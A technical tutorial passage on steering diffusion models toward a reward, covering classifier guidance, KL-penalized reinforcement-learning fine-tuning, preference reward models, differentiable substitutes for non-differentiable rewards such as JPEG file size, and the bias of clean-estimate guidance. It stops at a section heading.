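# Classifier guidance and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: steering a diffusion model toward a reward

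## How a diffusion model generates, and what it means to steer it toward a reward

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and biologists use diffusion models to propose protein and DNA sequences. Training on a large dataset teaches the model to produce plausible samples, but not which of them a particular user would prefer. Someone who needs images that people find attractive, or proteins that bind tightly to a target, usually has a second function, called the reward, that scores each finished sample, and wants samples that score as high as possible.

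Two families of methods steer a diffusion model toward high reward. Classifier guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts each denoising step in a direction that should raise the reward. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes the weights. The model generates samples, the reward function scores them, and training makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. The methods differ greatly in practice, but under the standard formulation they have the same target. The reason depends on how the unsteered model, called the base model, generates samples.

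### From noise to a sample

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the form of the method that most later work builds on, usually known as DDPM. It starts from a fixed recipe for destroying data. Take a clean sample x_0, such as an image with pixel values between −1 and 1, shrink it slightly, add a little Gaussian noise ε, and repeat this T times:

x_t = √(1−β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

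The small number β_t sets how much noise enters at step t. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so there is no need to walk through the steps one at a time. With a_t standing for the product (1−β_1)(1−β_2)…(1−β_t), the noisy sample at any level is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1−a_t) · ε

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule a_T is about 0.00004, so the last noisy sample keeps less than one percent of the original's amplitude and is practically pure noise.

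The learning is all in the reverse direction. Each training step picks an image, a noise level t and some noise ε, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network so that its output ε̂(x_t, t) comes closer to ε in squared error. One network serves every noise level, with t as an input. To generate, the sampler draws x_T from a standard Gaussian and then, for each t down to 1, draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ(x_t, t) and variance σ_t², where

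μ(x_t, t) = [x_t − β_t · ε̂(x_t, t) / √(1−a_t)] / √(1−β_t)

A Gaussian describes the reverse step well only because the forward steps are so small. The variance doesn't have to be learned. Ho and colleagues fixed it in advance and got similar results with two different settings. With the variance fixed, the network affects the sample only through the mean.

The same output ε̂ also yields a guess at the finished sample. Subtract the predicted noise from x_t, rescale, and the result is the clean estimate:

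x̂_0(x_t) = [x_t − √(1−a_t) · ε̂(x_t, t)] / √a_t

A well-trained network's clean estimate is the average of all the finished samples that x_t could still become, weighted by their probability, because the average is the guess that minimizes squared error. Early in a run, that average covers many different images and resembles none of them, but late in the run it is nearly the final image. When Ho and colleagues tracked the clean estimate through sampling, large features appeared first and details last. Any method that scores the clean estimate in place of a finished sample is therefore scoring an average of possible images, which is not itself a possible image.

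A third reading of the output is the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy samples at level t. It points in the direction in which a small change to x_t raises its probability fastest. It equals −ε̂(x_t, t)/√(1−a_t), which turns the mean of the reverse step into

μ(x_t, t) = [x_t + β_t · ∇ log p_t(x_t)] / √(1−β_t)

A denoising step thus moves the sample slightly toward higher probability, rescales it and adds fresh noise. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, write the step's mean in three ways, using the noise, the clean estimate or the score. The choice is a matter of convenience, and the score is the convenient one for steering. Every steered distribution discussed below is the base distribution times a factor, and multiplying a density by a factor adds the gradient of that factor's logarithm to the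 score.

Flow-matching models learn to predict a velocity instead of the noise. They generate by following a differential equation from the starting noise to the sample, usually with no randomness after the start. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula that converts this velocity into a score, so the same equations cover both diffusion and flow-matching models.

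A text-to-image model takes the prompt as one more input at every step, and the equations then hold prompt by prompt.

### Choosing a target

Maximizing the average reward, E[r(x_0)], is a poor goal on its own because it ignores what the base model has learned about how images look. The distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on whatever output scores highest among everything the reward function accepts, and that output may be an array of pixels that nobody would call a picture.

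The usual remedy is to charge for departures from the base model. Among all distributions p over finished samples, find the one that maximizes

E[r(x_0)] − α · KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p(x)/p_base(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p puts probability where the base model puts little. The number α is the price per unit of divergence. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, take this as the standard objective for fine-tuning, and it has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

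p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Replace p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/α) by Z · p_tilt(x) inside the objective, and it becomes

α · log Z − α · KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is at best zero, and it reaches zero only when p equals p_tilt.

Suppose the base model produces a dull image 90 percent of the time and a striking one 10 percent of the time, and the reward is 0 for dull and 1 for striking. The striking image's share rises to 23 percent at α = 1, 45 percent at α = 0.5, and 94 percent at α = 0.2. The formula depends on the ratio r/α, so α can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, because Z absorbs it. An output that the base model never produces keeps probability zero however high its reward, because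 tilting only reweights outputs the base model can already produce.

### The value function and the ideal step

A formula for the target is not yet a way to sample from it. The reward applies to finished samples, whereas the sampler has to choose x_{t−1} long before anything is finished. It needs a measure of how promising a noisy sample is, and the right measure turns out to be the value function

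v_t(x_t) = α · log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

The expectation is over the finished samples that the base model could reach from x_t. At t = 0 the sample is finished, so v_0 is the reward itself. Earlier in generation, v_t is higher than a plain average of the reward because the exponential gives extra weight to the best outcomes. For example, if a noisy sample has a one in ten chance of ending at reward 1 and otherwise ends at 0, the plain average is 0.1, while the value is 0.16 at α = 1 and 0.55 at α = 0.2. When α is small, the penalty for departing from the base model is small, so even a slim chance of a good result gives a sample a high value, since the later steps can be steered toward that result.

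The ideal steered step takes the base model's step and reweights it by the value of where it lands:

p_tilt(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) / exp(v_t(x_t)/α)

The denominator is the normalizing constant, because averaging exp(v_{t−1}/α) over the base model's next step gives exp(v_t/α) by definition. When we multiply the probabilities of all the steps in a run, each step's denominator cancels the exponential in the numerator of the step before it. The product is the base model's probability for the run, times exp(r(x_0)/α), divided by exp(v_T(x_T)/α). Apart from that last factor, which depends only on the starting noise, this is the tilted distribution.

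The leftover factor can make the result wrong. In the theorem that Uehara and colleagues give in their 2024 tutorial, the ideal steps produce the tilted distribution exactly, but the draw of the starting noise counts as one of the steps and is reweighted too. Most practitioners still draw x_T from an ordinary Gaussian. The result is then right for every reward only if v_T is constant, which requires the finished sample to be independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that DDPM sampling meets this condition because it adds enough fresh noise along the way to remove the starting noise's influence. Flow-matching models and DDIM, a widely used alternative sampler for diffusion models, do not meet it when they run without randomness. Each step then has only one possible outcome, so reweighting changes nothing and fine-tuning on the penalized objective has no effect.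 Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve this by fine-tuning with a particular noise schedule that makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. After fine-tuning, the model can go back to sampling without noise.

Even with the starting noise handled, nobody can compute the ideal steps exactly for a model of realistic size. The value function has no closed form, and estimating it by brute force would mean denoising every noisy sample to completion many times. A sampler also can't try every possible x_{t−1}, because the space has as many dimensions as an image has pixel values. Uehara and colleagues organize their 2025 review around these two obstacles and describe guidance methods as different approximations to the same ideal step.

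### Conditioning on a class is a special case

Classifier guidance began as a way of asking for a class of image, such as a dog, from a model with no notion of classes. At first sight that has little to do with rewards. But let the reward be the log-probability that a classifier assigns to the class y, so that r(x) = log p(y|x), and set α = 1. Then exp(r(x)/α) is simply p(y|x), and the tilted distribution is

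p_base(x) · p(y|x) / Z = p(x|y)

by Bayes' rule, with Z equal to the overall frequency of class y among the base model's samples. Asking for a dog is the same as tilting toward images that a classifier labels as dogs, at a price of exactly one. Restoring a damaged photograph fits the scheme too, with the log-likelihood of the damaged version, given a candidate original, as the reward.

The value function also takes a familiar form in this case. It becomes log E[p(y|x_0) | x_t], which is log p(y|x_t), the log-probability of the class given only the noisy sample. A classifier trained on noisy images can estimate that directly. The score of the class-conditional distribution then splits into two parts:

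∇ log p_t(x_t|y) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p(y|x_t)

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this split as the foundation of guidance. The base model supplies the first term, and guidance methods differ in how they approximate the second. For an arbitrary reward, the second term is ∇v_t(x_t)/α. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) obtains the same correction by subtracting the original score from the score of the reward-reweighted distribution. It proves that, with exact scores and infinitely small steps, adding any positive multiple of this difference raises the average of exp(r/α), or leaves it unchanged where the two scores already agree.

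However, a sampler can raise the reward without sampling from the tilted distribution. Lai and colleagues show that the common deterministic form of guided sampling generally misses the tilted distribution even when the scores and the numerical integration are perfect. One source of the gap is the guidance scale ω. Users often multiply the classifier's gradient by an ω greater than 1, as though the reward were ω · log p(y|x). The correct value function for that reward is log E[p(y|x_0)^ω | x_t], but the scaled gradient is the gradient of ω · log E[p(y|x_0) | x_t], which applies the power after averaging. The two expressions are equal at ω = 1 and generally differ above it.

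### One target, two routes

Fine-tuning reaches the tilted distribution through the same algebra. In practice the penalty applies to each denoising step, and training looks for the weights that maximize

E[r(x_0)] − α · Σ_t E[KL(p(· | x_t) ‖ p_base(· | x_t))]

Summed over the steps, this penalty measures the divergence between whole runs and the base model's runs. This divergence is never less than the divergence between the finished samples alone. The two are equal at the optimum, because the ideal steps change how often each finished sample appears but not the relative frequencies of the runs that end at it. So the step-by-step objective has the same solution as the objective over finished samples, subject to the same condition on the starting noise.

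Guidance and KL-penalized fine-tuning therefore aim at the same distribution. Guidance keeps the base model's weights and corrects each sampling step with an approximation to the value function. Fine-tuning looks for new weights whose ordinary steps already include the correction, so the sampler no longer needs the reward or the value function. Uehara and colleagues classify classifier guidance as one of several algorithms for the fine-tuning problem, and they point out that the others can handle conditioning on a class equally well. Errors in guidance come from a poor estimate of the value function, whereas fine-tuning seldom computes a value function and is inaccurate when the optimization stops early or the network cannot represent the ideal steps. Fine-tuning also requires the user to choose a strength α before training, and a new α usually means a new round of fine-tuning, as Jiao and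 colleagues note, whereas a guidance scale can change from one sample to the next.

The tilted distribution is the target of fine-tuning only when the penalty is included. Several of the most popular fine-tuning algorithms also work with α = 0, and the target is then the highest average reward, wherever that lies. The base model provides only the initial weights, so how closely the fine-tuned model still resembles it depends on when training stops. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observed in 2024 that most methods for fine-tuning diffusion models on a reward largely ignored the base distribution, in contrast to the practice with language models. They also warned that when the reward is itself a neural network, some of its highest scores go to inputs that exploit its mistakes, and the resulting images contain unwanted artifacts. An experiment that compares guidance with unpenalized fine-tuning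 therefore compares two goals as well as two methods, and a higher reward for the fine-tuned model does not by itself show that fine-tuning is the better way to reach the tilted distribution.

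## Establishing what kind of reward you have

The formula for the tilted distribution only requires the reward to return a number for each finished sample. The methods that target this distribution require more, and four properties of the reward determine which of them a user can run.

Guidance and some kinds of fine-tuning need the reward's derivative with respect to the sample, which is how much the score changes when a pixel or an atom changes. A learned reward may lack this derivative, even though nearly all learned rewards are trained by gradient descent and so are differentiable in their own weights. In *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a graph neural network to score molecules but could not differentiate it with respect to the molecule's bonds, because the bonds enter the network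 as a fixed pattern of connections.

The derivative must also be informative. Some rewards change only in jumps, so their derivative is zero at almost every sample. A gradient method applied to such a reward runs without an error but has no effect.

Guidance also has to score samples that are still noisy, while most rewards work only on finished ones. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes two remedies. One is to train a scorer on noisy samples, which rules out off-the-shelf scorers. The other is to apply an off-the-shelf scorer to the model's estimate of the clean sample, but early in sampling that estimate is unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Fine-tuning methods that score only the finished image avoid the problem.

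The resources needed for each reward query also matter. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) plots the reward its models reached against the number of reward queries, because scoring is the bottleneck in many applications. Li and colleagues point out that using gradients adds computing time and memory for the backward pass.

### Five cases

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, has a usable gradient. Its score is

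s(x) = w · f(x) + b

where f(x) is the image's CLIP embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that matches images with captions. The score is linear in the embedding but not in the pixels, and the chain rule carries w back through CLIP to give a gradient for every pixel. Black and colleagues put the training data at 176,000 human ratings. That is only part of it: Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, lists 176,000 rated AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography-contest website. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, which had slightly lower error, and kept the linear model because its rankings looked better by eye. The predictor ignores the prompt, so its gradient cannot pull an image toward what the user asked for. It also encodes the taste of particular raters. *The Algorithmic Gaze*, a 2026 audit of the predictor, found that filtering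 a large image collection by this score disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed images whose captions mention men.

The gradient of JPEG file size is useless, even though this reward looks just as simple. Black and colleagues used it as a test case because captions rarely mention file size, so no prompt can request it. They fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels so that only image content affected file size. A JPEG encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, turns each block into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded values, so the compressed file stays the same. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient through standard JPEG at three quality settings and got exactly zero for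 every pixel. Their study is a small proof of concept, but the zero follows from the definition of rounding, so testing more images would not change it.

With a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text, whether the reward has a useful gradient depends on how the user extracts the score. Black and colleagues used one such model, LLaVA, to describe each generated image, and the reward was the similarity in meaning between that description and the prompt. Although neural networks produce and compare the description, it is a string of words, which stay the same under tiny changes to the pixels until one of them switches, so no useful gradient passes through. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, instead asked a model whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and took the probability of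 the answer "Yes" as the score. That probability varies smoothly with the pixels, so the user can compute its gradient if they have the model's weights and not just access to a paid service. Su and colleagues tested how well the probability ranks images, but not how well its gradient steers them.

Black-box rewards are most common in drug design. A docking program searches for the position in which a small molecule best fits a protein and estimates how strongly the two bind. Li and colleagues used one, QuickVina 2, with four target proteins, and it returned scores without derivatives. It also needs an actual molecule, and a half-denoised sample usually is not one. Using a learned model instead does not always provide a usable gradient. Uehara and colleagues note in their 2025 review that many learned rewards in this field take molecular fingerprints as input, which are lists of bits recording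 the substructures a molecule contains. A neural network that takes a fingerprint as input is differentiable with respect to the bits, but the step from atoms to bits is discrete, so no gradient reaches the atoms.

In the last case, the reward is a person's judgment of an image. There is no formula to differentiate, and nobody could estimate the gradient by trial and error, because a 512-by-512 color image has 786,432 pixel values and a rater would have to notice the effect of nudging each one. People are also slow. A policy-gradient run that Clark and colleagues used for comparison made 50,000 reward queries, which would take one rater about 139 hours at ten seconds per image.

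### From human choices to a score with a gradient

When an experiment uses human preference as the reward, that reward usually has a gradient, because it tends to be a neural network trained on many people's past judgments. Papers sometimes describe human preference as a reward without a gradient, but this is true only of a person judging the images directly. The LAION predictor learned from numerical ratings. Most later preference models learned from choices between two images for the same prompt, so their training needs a way to turn choices into scores.

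The standard answer is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(x, c) is the score of image x for prompt c, the probability that a rater prefers x_w to x_l is

P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training looks for the network weights under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

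−log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

with x_w as the winner. A pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 3 contributes 0.05 to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes 3.05, so mistakes dominate the training. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also mentions the more general Plackett–Luce model, which covers rankings of several images.

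*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so it fits the data equally well. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable. This doesn't affect steering, because such a shift leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. If the scores are right, the exponential of r(a, c) − r(b, c) is the odds that a rater prefers image a to image b, and tilting at α = 1 multiplies the base model's odds of producing a rather than b by that same factor.

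Not all published scorers use that scale. Clark and colleagues report an average HPSv2 preference score of 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.35 for their best fine-tuned version. When they combined three rewards, they needed weights of 10, 2 and 0.05 because the gradients differed so much in size. A value of α or a guidance scale that works with one preference model will generally not suit another.

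Su and colleagues list ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 among the widely used preference models of 2026. PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices. PickScore's data came from users generating pictures in a web app, and HPSv2's came from annotators comparing images from many generators. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and was trained on more than a million pairs. The newest scorers are larger. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters, trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard and used together with PickScore.

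All of these output a numerical score and have a gradient. With the newer generative reward models, which include RewardDance and UnifiedReward according to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a user has to check whether the score is a probability or a written verdict. A model trained to answer with a sentence such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", as in *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), provides no gradient through its words and needs a second image to judge the first.

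A gradient is only as reliable as the score it is computed from. Su and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with human choices between images, and how often it chose the right caption for an image over one that rearranged or misplaced the same objects. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Human choices | Rearranged objects | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
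| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% |

Preference training made HPSv3 better at predicting which images people prefer, but worse than the model it started from at identifying what an image shows. The caption tests are only indirect evidence about steering, because they vary the text for a fixed image, while steering changes the image for a fixed text. Still, it would be unwise to expect PickScore's gradient to move a cat from the left of a dog to the right.

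The scores are least reliable on images unlike the training data, and steering tends to produce such images. *AutoRubric-T2I* warns that a generator can raise a preference score by changing brightness, contrast or saturation without following the prompt. The Arena model's training randomly varied these properties and added pixel noise to make its score less sensitive to them.

### Four routes without a gradient

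A user whose reward has no usable gradient has four options. The first is to build a differentiable substitute and use its gradient instead. The second is to guide sampling without the reward's gradient, for instance by drawing several candidates at each denoising step and keeping the most promising, or by learning a value function from black-box scores. The third is to fine-tune with policy gradients, which need only the scores of finished samples. Black and colleagues developed DDPO for this situation and applied it to rewards based on file size and on LLaVA's descriptions. The fourth is to fine-tune directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by making the preferred sample more likely relative to the rejected one. This suits human choices particularly well because they already come as pairs, but the user can also make pairs from any black-box score by treating the higher-scoring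 of two samples as the preferred one.

These routes also work for differentiable rewards. Clark and colleagues argue against using them by default, because many rewards are differentiable or have a close differentiable approximation, and reinforcement learning then discards useful information. Whether their argument holds for a particular reward depends on how good the approximation is.

### What a substitute costs

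JPEG is the favorable case, because the algorithm is public and only the rounding needs replacing. One option, which Fardin and colleagues chose, is to round as usual when computing the result and pretend during the backward pass that no rounding took place. Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020), in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff*, replaced the rounding itself with

round(u) + (u − round(u))³

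which has the derivative 3(u − round(u))². This is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The result differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compared the cubic with a Fourier approximation on 1,000 images and found the cubic more accurate at every quality setting.

Such a substitute needs no training data, but small errors in its parts add up. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich (2024) reports a version whose output is closer to real JPEG than the previous best, by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 at strong compression. Those gaps are factors of about 2 and 9 in squared error, so two implementations of differentiable JPEG can behave quite differently. Kornia, an open-source vision library, includes a ready-made version, with a warning that it only approximates the standard software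 and that pixels pushed outside the valid range pass no gradient. *Divide-and-Conquer Posterior Sampling for Denoising Diffusion Priors* (2024) already uses a differentiable JPEG inside diffusion sampling to restore compressed images.

Clark and colleagues also used one in DRaFT, their method of fine-tuning with reward gradients, but the reward changed along with the code. They fixed the compression ratio at four to one and rewarded a small difference between the image and its decompressed copy:

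r(x_0) = −‖x_0 − decompress(compress(x_0))‖²

Black and colleagues rewarded small file size. Both rewards favor plain backgrounds and smooth surfaces, but they measure different quantities, so "compressibility" scores from the two papers can't be compared. Luo and colleagues provide a substitute for file size, using small networks trained to estimate the number of bits that the rounded coefficients would take up. On 100 images, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 with the true rates, with a slight overestimate for large files. That fit is impressive, but it was measured on ordinary photographs. Steering depends on both the value and the slope of the estimate for images that the optimizer has pushed toward extremes.

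If there is no algorithm to copy, the substitute has to learn from scored examples, which may be expensive. For their DNA and RNA tasks, Li and colleagues used datasets of about 700,000 and 300,000 laboratory measurements, respectively. Uehara and colleagues note that experimental datasets for proteins are often small, so practitioners supplement them with features from large pretrained models. When the original reward is slow to query, a substitute can be worth building just to query the original less often, and in that case it need not be differentiable.

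Li and colleagues' experiments also give some idea of how learned substitutes perform in guidance, because one baseline was a gradient-guided method with a learned network in place of each black-box reward. It reduced the median file size from 101 kilobytes to 60, compared with 71 for generating several unguided images and keeping the smallest. (The figure listed for the best tenth of guided samples is slightly worse than the median, so one of the two must be wrong.) It barely improved molecules, raising the median docking score for one protein from 7.15 to 7.35, while picking the best of several unguided molecules gave 10.00. This may be partly because the gradient did not reach the bonds. But the same baseline also failed to raise the LAION aesthetic score, which is already differentiable and needs no substitute, so the substitutes cannot fully explain the poor results. Picking the best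 of several unguided samples needs no gradient or training, so it is worth trying before building a substitute.

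## Steering during sampling with a gradient

When a reward has an informative gradient, most guidance methods use the sampling loop that Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) developed in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* to steer samples toward an image class. These methods differ in where the gradient comes from.

### Classifier guidance

An unguided step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance Σ the base model computes from x_t. To steer toward a class y, Dhariwal and Nichol multiply the density of each possible x_{t−1} by the probability that a classifier gives to y at that point:

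p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) = C · p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t) · p(y | x_{t−1})

The constant C makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the ideal step toward the tilted distribution, with the log-probability of the class as the reward. Nobody can sample from it directly, because the product of a Gaussian and a neural network's output has no standard form. The solution is to replace the classifier's log-probability by its first-order expansion around μ:

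log p(y | x_{t−1}) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x_{t−1} − μ) · g

Here g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to x, taken at x = μ. The logarithm of the Gaussian is −½ (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ) plus a constant. Adding the linear term and completing the square gives

−½ (x_{t−1} − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ − Σg) + constant

This is the log-density of a Gaussian with the same variance and the mean μ + Σg, so guidance only shifts the mean. If a pixel's variance in the step is 0.01 and its gradient is 5, its mean shifts by 0.05, half a standard deviation of the noise added in that step. The approximation is good when g barely changes over the width of the step, which is true when the sampler takes many small steps, because Σ is then tiny.

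The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw x_T from a standard Gaussian.
2. For each t from T down to 1, compute μ and Σ with the base model, and compute g = ∇log p(y|x_t) by backpropagating through the classifier.
3. Draw x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ + ωΣg and variance Σ, and go on to the next t.

The guidance scale ω is 1 in the derivation. The algorithm takes the gradient at x_t rather than μ, which makes little difference when the steps are small. Strictly, the starting noise x_T should also depend on the class, but Dhariwal and Nichol point out that it is almost Gaussian for every class.

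This version fails for the deterministic DDIM sampler. It adds no noise, so Σ is zero and the shift vanishes. For DDIM, Dhariwal and Nichol change the predicted noise instead. The score is −ε̂/√(1−a_t), so adding the classifier's gradient to the score is the same as using

ε̂_guided = ε̂(x_t, t) − √(1−a_t) · ∇log p(y|x_t)

in the ordinary DDIM update. With this version they cut sampling from 250 steps to 25. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images for which lower is better, rose only from 4.59 to 5.44.

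### Why the classifier must see noisy samples

Both versions apply the classifier to x_t, which is largely noise for most of the run. A classifier trained only on clean photographs gives no useful gradient on such inputs (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023, *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*). Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained a classifier on ImageNet images with the same noise as in the diffusion model's training, and gave it the noise level as an input. They built it from the downsampling half of the diffusion network and added random crops to reduce overfitting.

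The drawback is that every new scorer needs its own training run. Bansal and colleagues cite a team that had to retrain CLIP from scratch on noisy images to use it for guidance, which took a great deal of compute.

### Why the scale had to rise

At a guidance scale of ω = 1, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gave the wanted class a probability of about 50 percent for the finished images, but the images did not look like that class. Raising the scale increased the probability to nearly 100 percent, and the images matched the class. An unconditional ImageNet model had an FID of 26.2 without guidance. A scale of 1 worsened it to 33.0, and a scale of 10 improved it to 12.0.

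Dhariwal and Nichol explain that a large scale ω has the effect of raising the classifier's probability to the power ω, which concentrates the samples on images the classifier recognizes most easily and loses some diversity. This explains what a scale of 10 does, but not why a scale of 1 fails, since a perfect base model and a perfect classifier would produce genuine samples of the class at that scale. The most likely cause is the classifier's gradient. A classifier is trained to output the right probabilities on its training images, but its gradient between those images can still be wrong.

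Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also worry that guided samples might score well on FID partly because they suit classifiers. FID relies on an image classifier, and following a classifier's gradient is how attackers make adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a classifier without altering what people see. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. But their classifier was trained on noisy images, unlike most rewards, so this result may not carry over.

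### From a class to a reward

Nothing in the derivation depends on p(y|x) being a classifier. For a general reward, the ideal step multiplies the base model's density by exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α), where v is the value function. The same expansion then gives a Gaussian with the mean

μ + Σ · ∇v_t(x_t)/α

and 1/α takes the place of the guidance scale. Uehara and colleagues call this value-weighted sampling. What remains is to find the gradient of the value function, and a user who does not want to train a network on noisy samples usually takes a shortcut. It scores the clean estimate as if it were the finished sample:

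v_t(x_t) ≈ r(x̂_0(x_t))

By the chain rule, the gradient of the right-hand side is

∇_{x_t} r(x̂_0(x_t)) = Jᵀ · ∇r(x̂_0)

where J is the derivative of the clean estimate with respect to x_t. The factor ∇r is why this kind of guidance needs a differentiable reward.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022) used the shortcut to restore damaged images, with the log-likelihood of the damaged version as the reward. Bansal and colleagues extended the idea to off-the-shelf networks in a method they called universal guidance. They steered Stable Diffusion with CLIP, a segmentation network, a face recognizer and an object detector, none of them trained on noisy images. They found that the clean estimate, though imperfect, was close enough to an image for these networks to give useful feedback. The method can work even when part of the pipeline is not differentiable.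 Their face pipeline crops the face with a detector that has no gradient, so they treated the crop as fixed and differentiated only the recognizer.

Universal guidance has two further components. One, backward guidance, is for cases where the gradient is too weak to enforce the request but a larger scale makes sampling unstable. Bansal and colleagues used gradient descent to find a change Δ to the clean estimate that satisfied the scorer better, then applied it to the noisy sample by subtracting √(a_t/(1−a_t)) · Δ from the predicted noise. The search does not differentiate the denoiser, so each step takes little compute. With an unconditional ImageNet model and an object detector, the ordinary gradient alone produced objects of the wrong kind or in the wrong place, and adding backward guidance corrected them.

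The other component addresses artifacts by repeating each sampling step, between 2 and 10 times in most experiments. Before each repetition, the sampler adds noise to return to the previous noise level. Repeating the step gives the base model more chances to move the sample back toward realistic images. Lowering the guidance scale had not solved the problem, because for complicated scorers no single scale produced images that were both realistic and a good match. Sampling time grows in proportion to the number of repetitions.

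### The reward of an average

The clean estimate is an average of possible finished samples, and its reward generally differs from their average reward. Suppose a finished sample is a single number, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the reward is its square. Both outcomes have reward 1, so the value function is 1 for every noisy sample and its gradient is zero. But the clean estimate lies between −1 and +1, and its square grows as x_t moves away from 0, where both outcomes are equally likely. The shortcut of scoring the clean estimate therefore pushes x_t toward one outcome early, without increasing the final reward. With images, the average of many possible pictures is blurry, so a reward that penalizes blur gives a gradient toward a sharper average, which need not lead to a better picture.

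A second example shows the size of the error. Suppose the finished sample given x_t is Gaussian, with mean x̂_0(x_t) and variance s_t² in each direction, and the reward is −‖x_0 − a‖² for some target point a. The expectation in the value function then has a closed form:

v_t(x_t)/α = −‖x̂_0(x_t) − a‖² / (α + 2s_t²) + constant

The shortcut gives the same expression with α alone in the denominator. It points in the right direction but is too large by a factor of 1 + 2s_t²/α. At the start of a run, s_t² is as large as the variance of the data, so if that variance and α are both 1, the factor is 3. It falls to 1 as the sample becomes clean.

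Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculated the effect of this excess for guidance that draws one possible finished sample at each step and differentiates its reward. For a Gaussian and this reward, the resulting push equals the shortcut's on average. With data of variance 1 and α = 1, the tilted distribution moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and has a variance of 0.33. The guided samples overshoot the target by 8 percent of the distance and have a variance of 0.14. At α = 1/3, their variance is nearly 60 times too small. This reward is a simple parabola with no flaws for the sampler to exploit, so the approximation in the guidance is enough to cause over-optimization, even without a badly trained reward model.

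The shortcut is exact only in special cases. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) gives the condition that the likelihood, which corresponds to exp(r/α) here, is a linear function of the finished sample plus a constant. Few rewards of interest come close to meeting it. The paper that introduced diffusion posterior sampling provided an error bound, but *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) points out that the bound applies to the likelihood and not to its gradient. The gradient moves the sample, and it can be wrong even when the likelihood is nearly right everywhere.

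### Why more samples do not remove the bias

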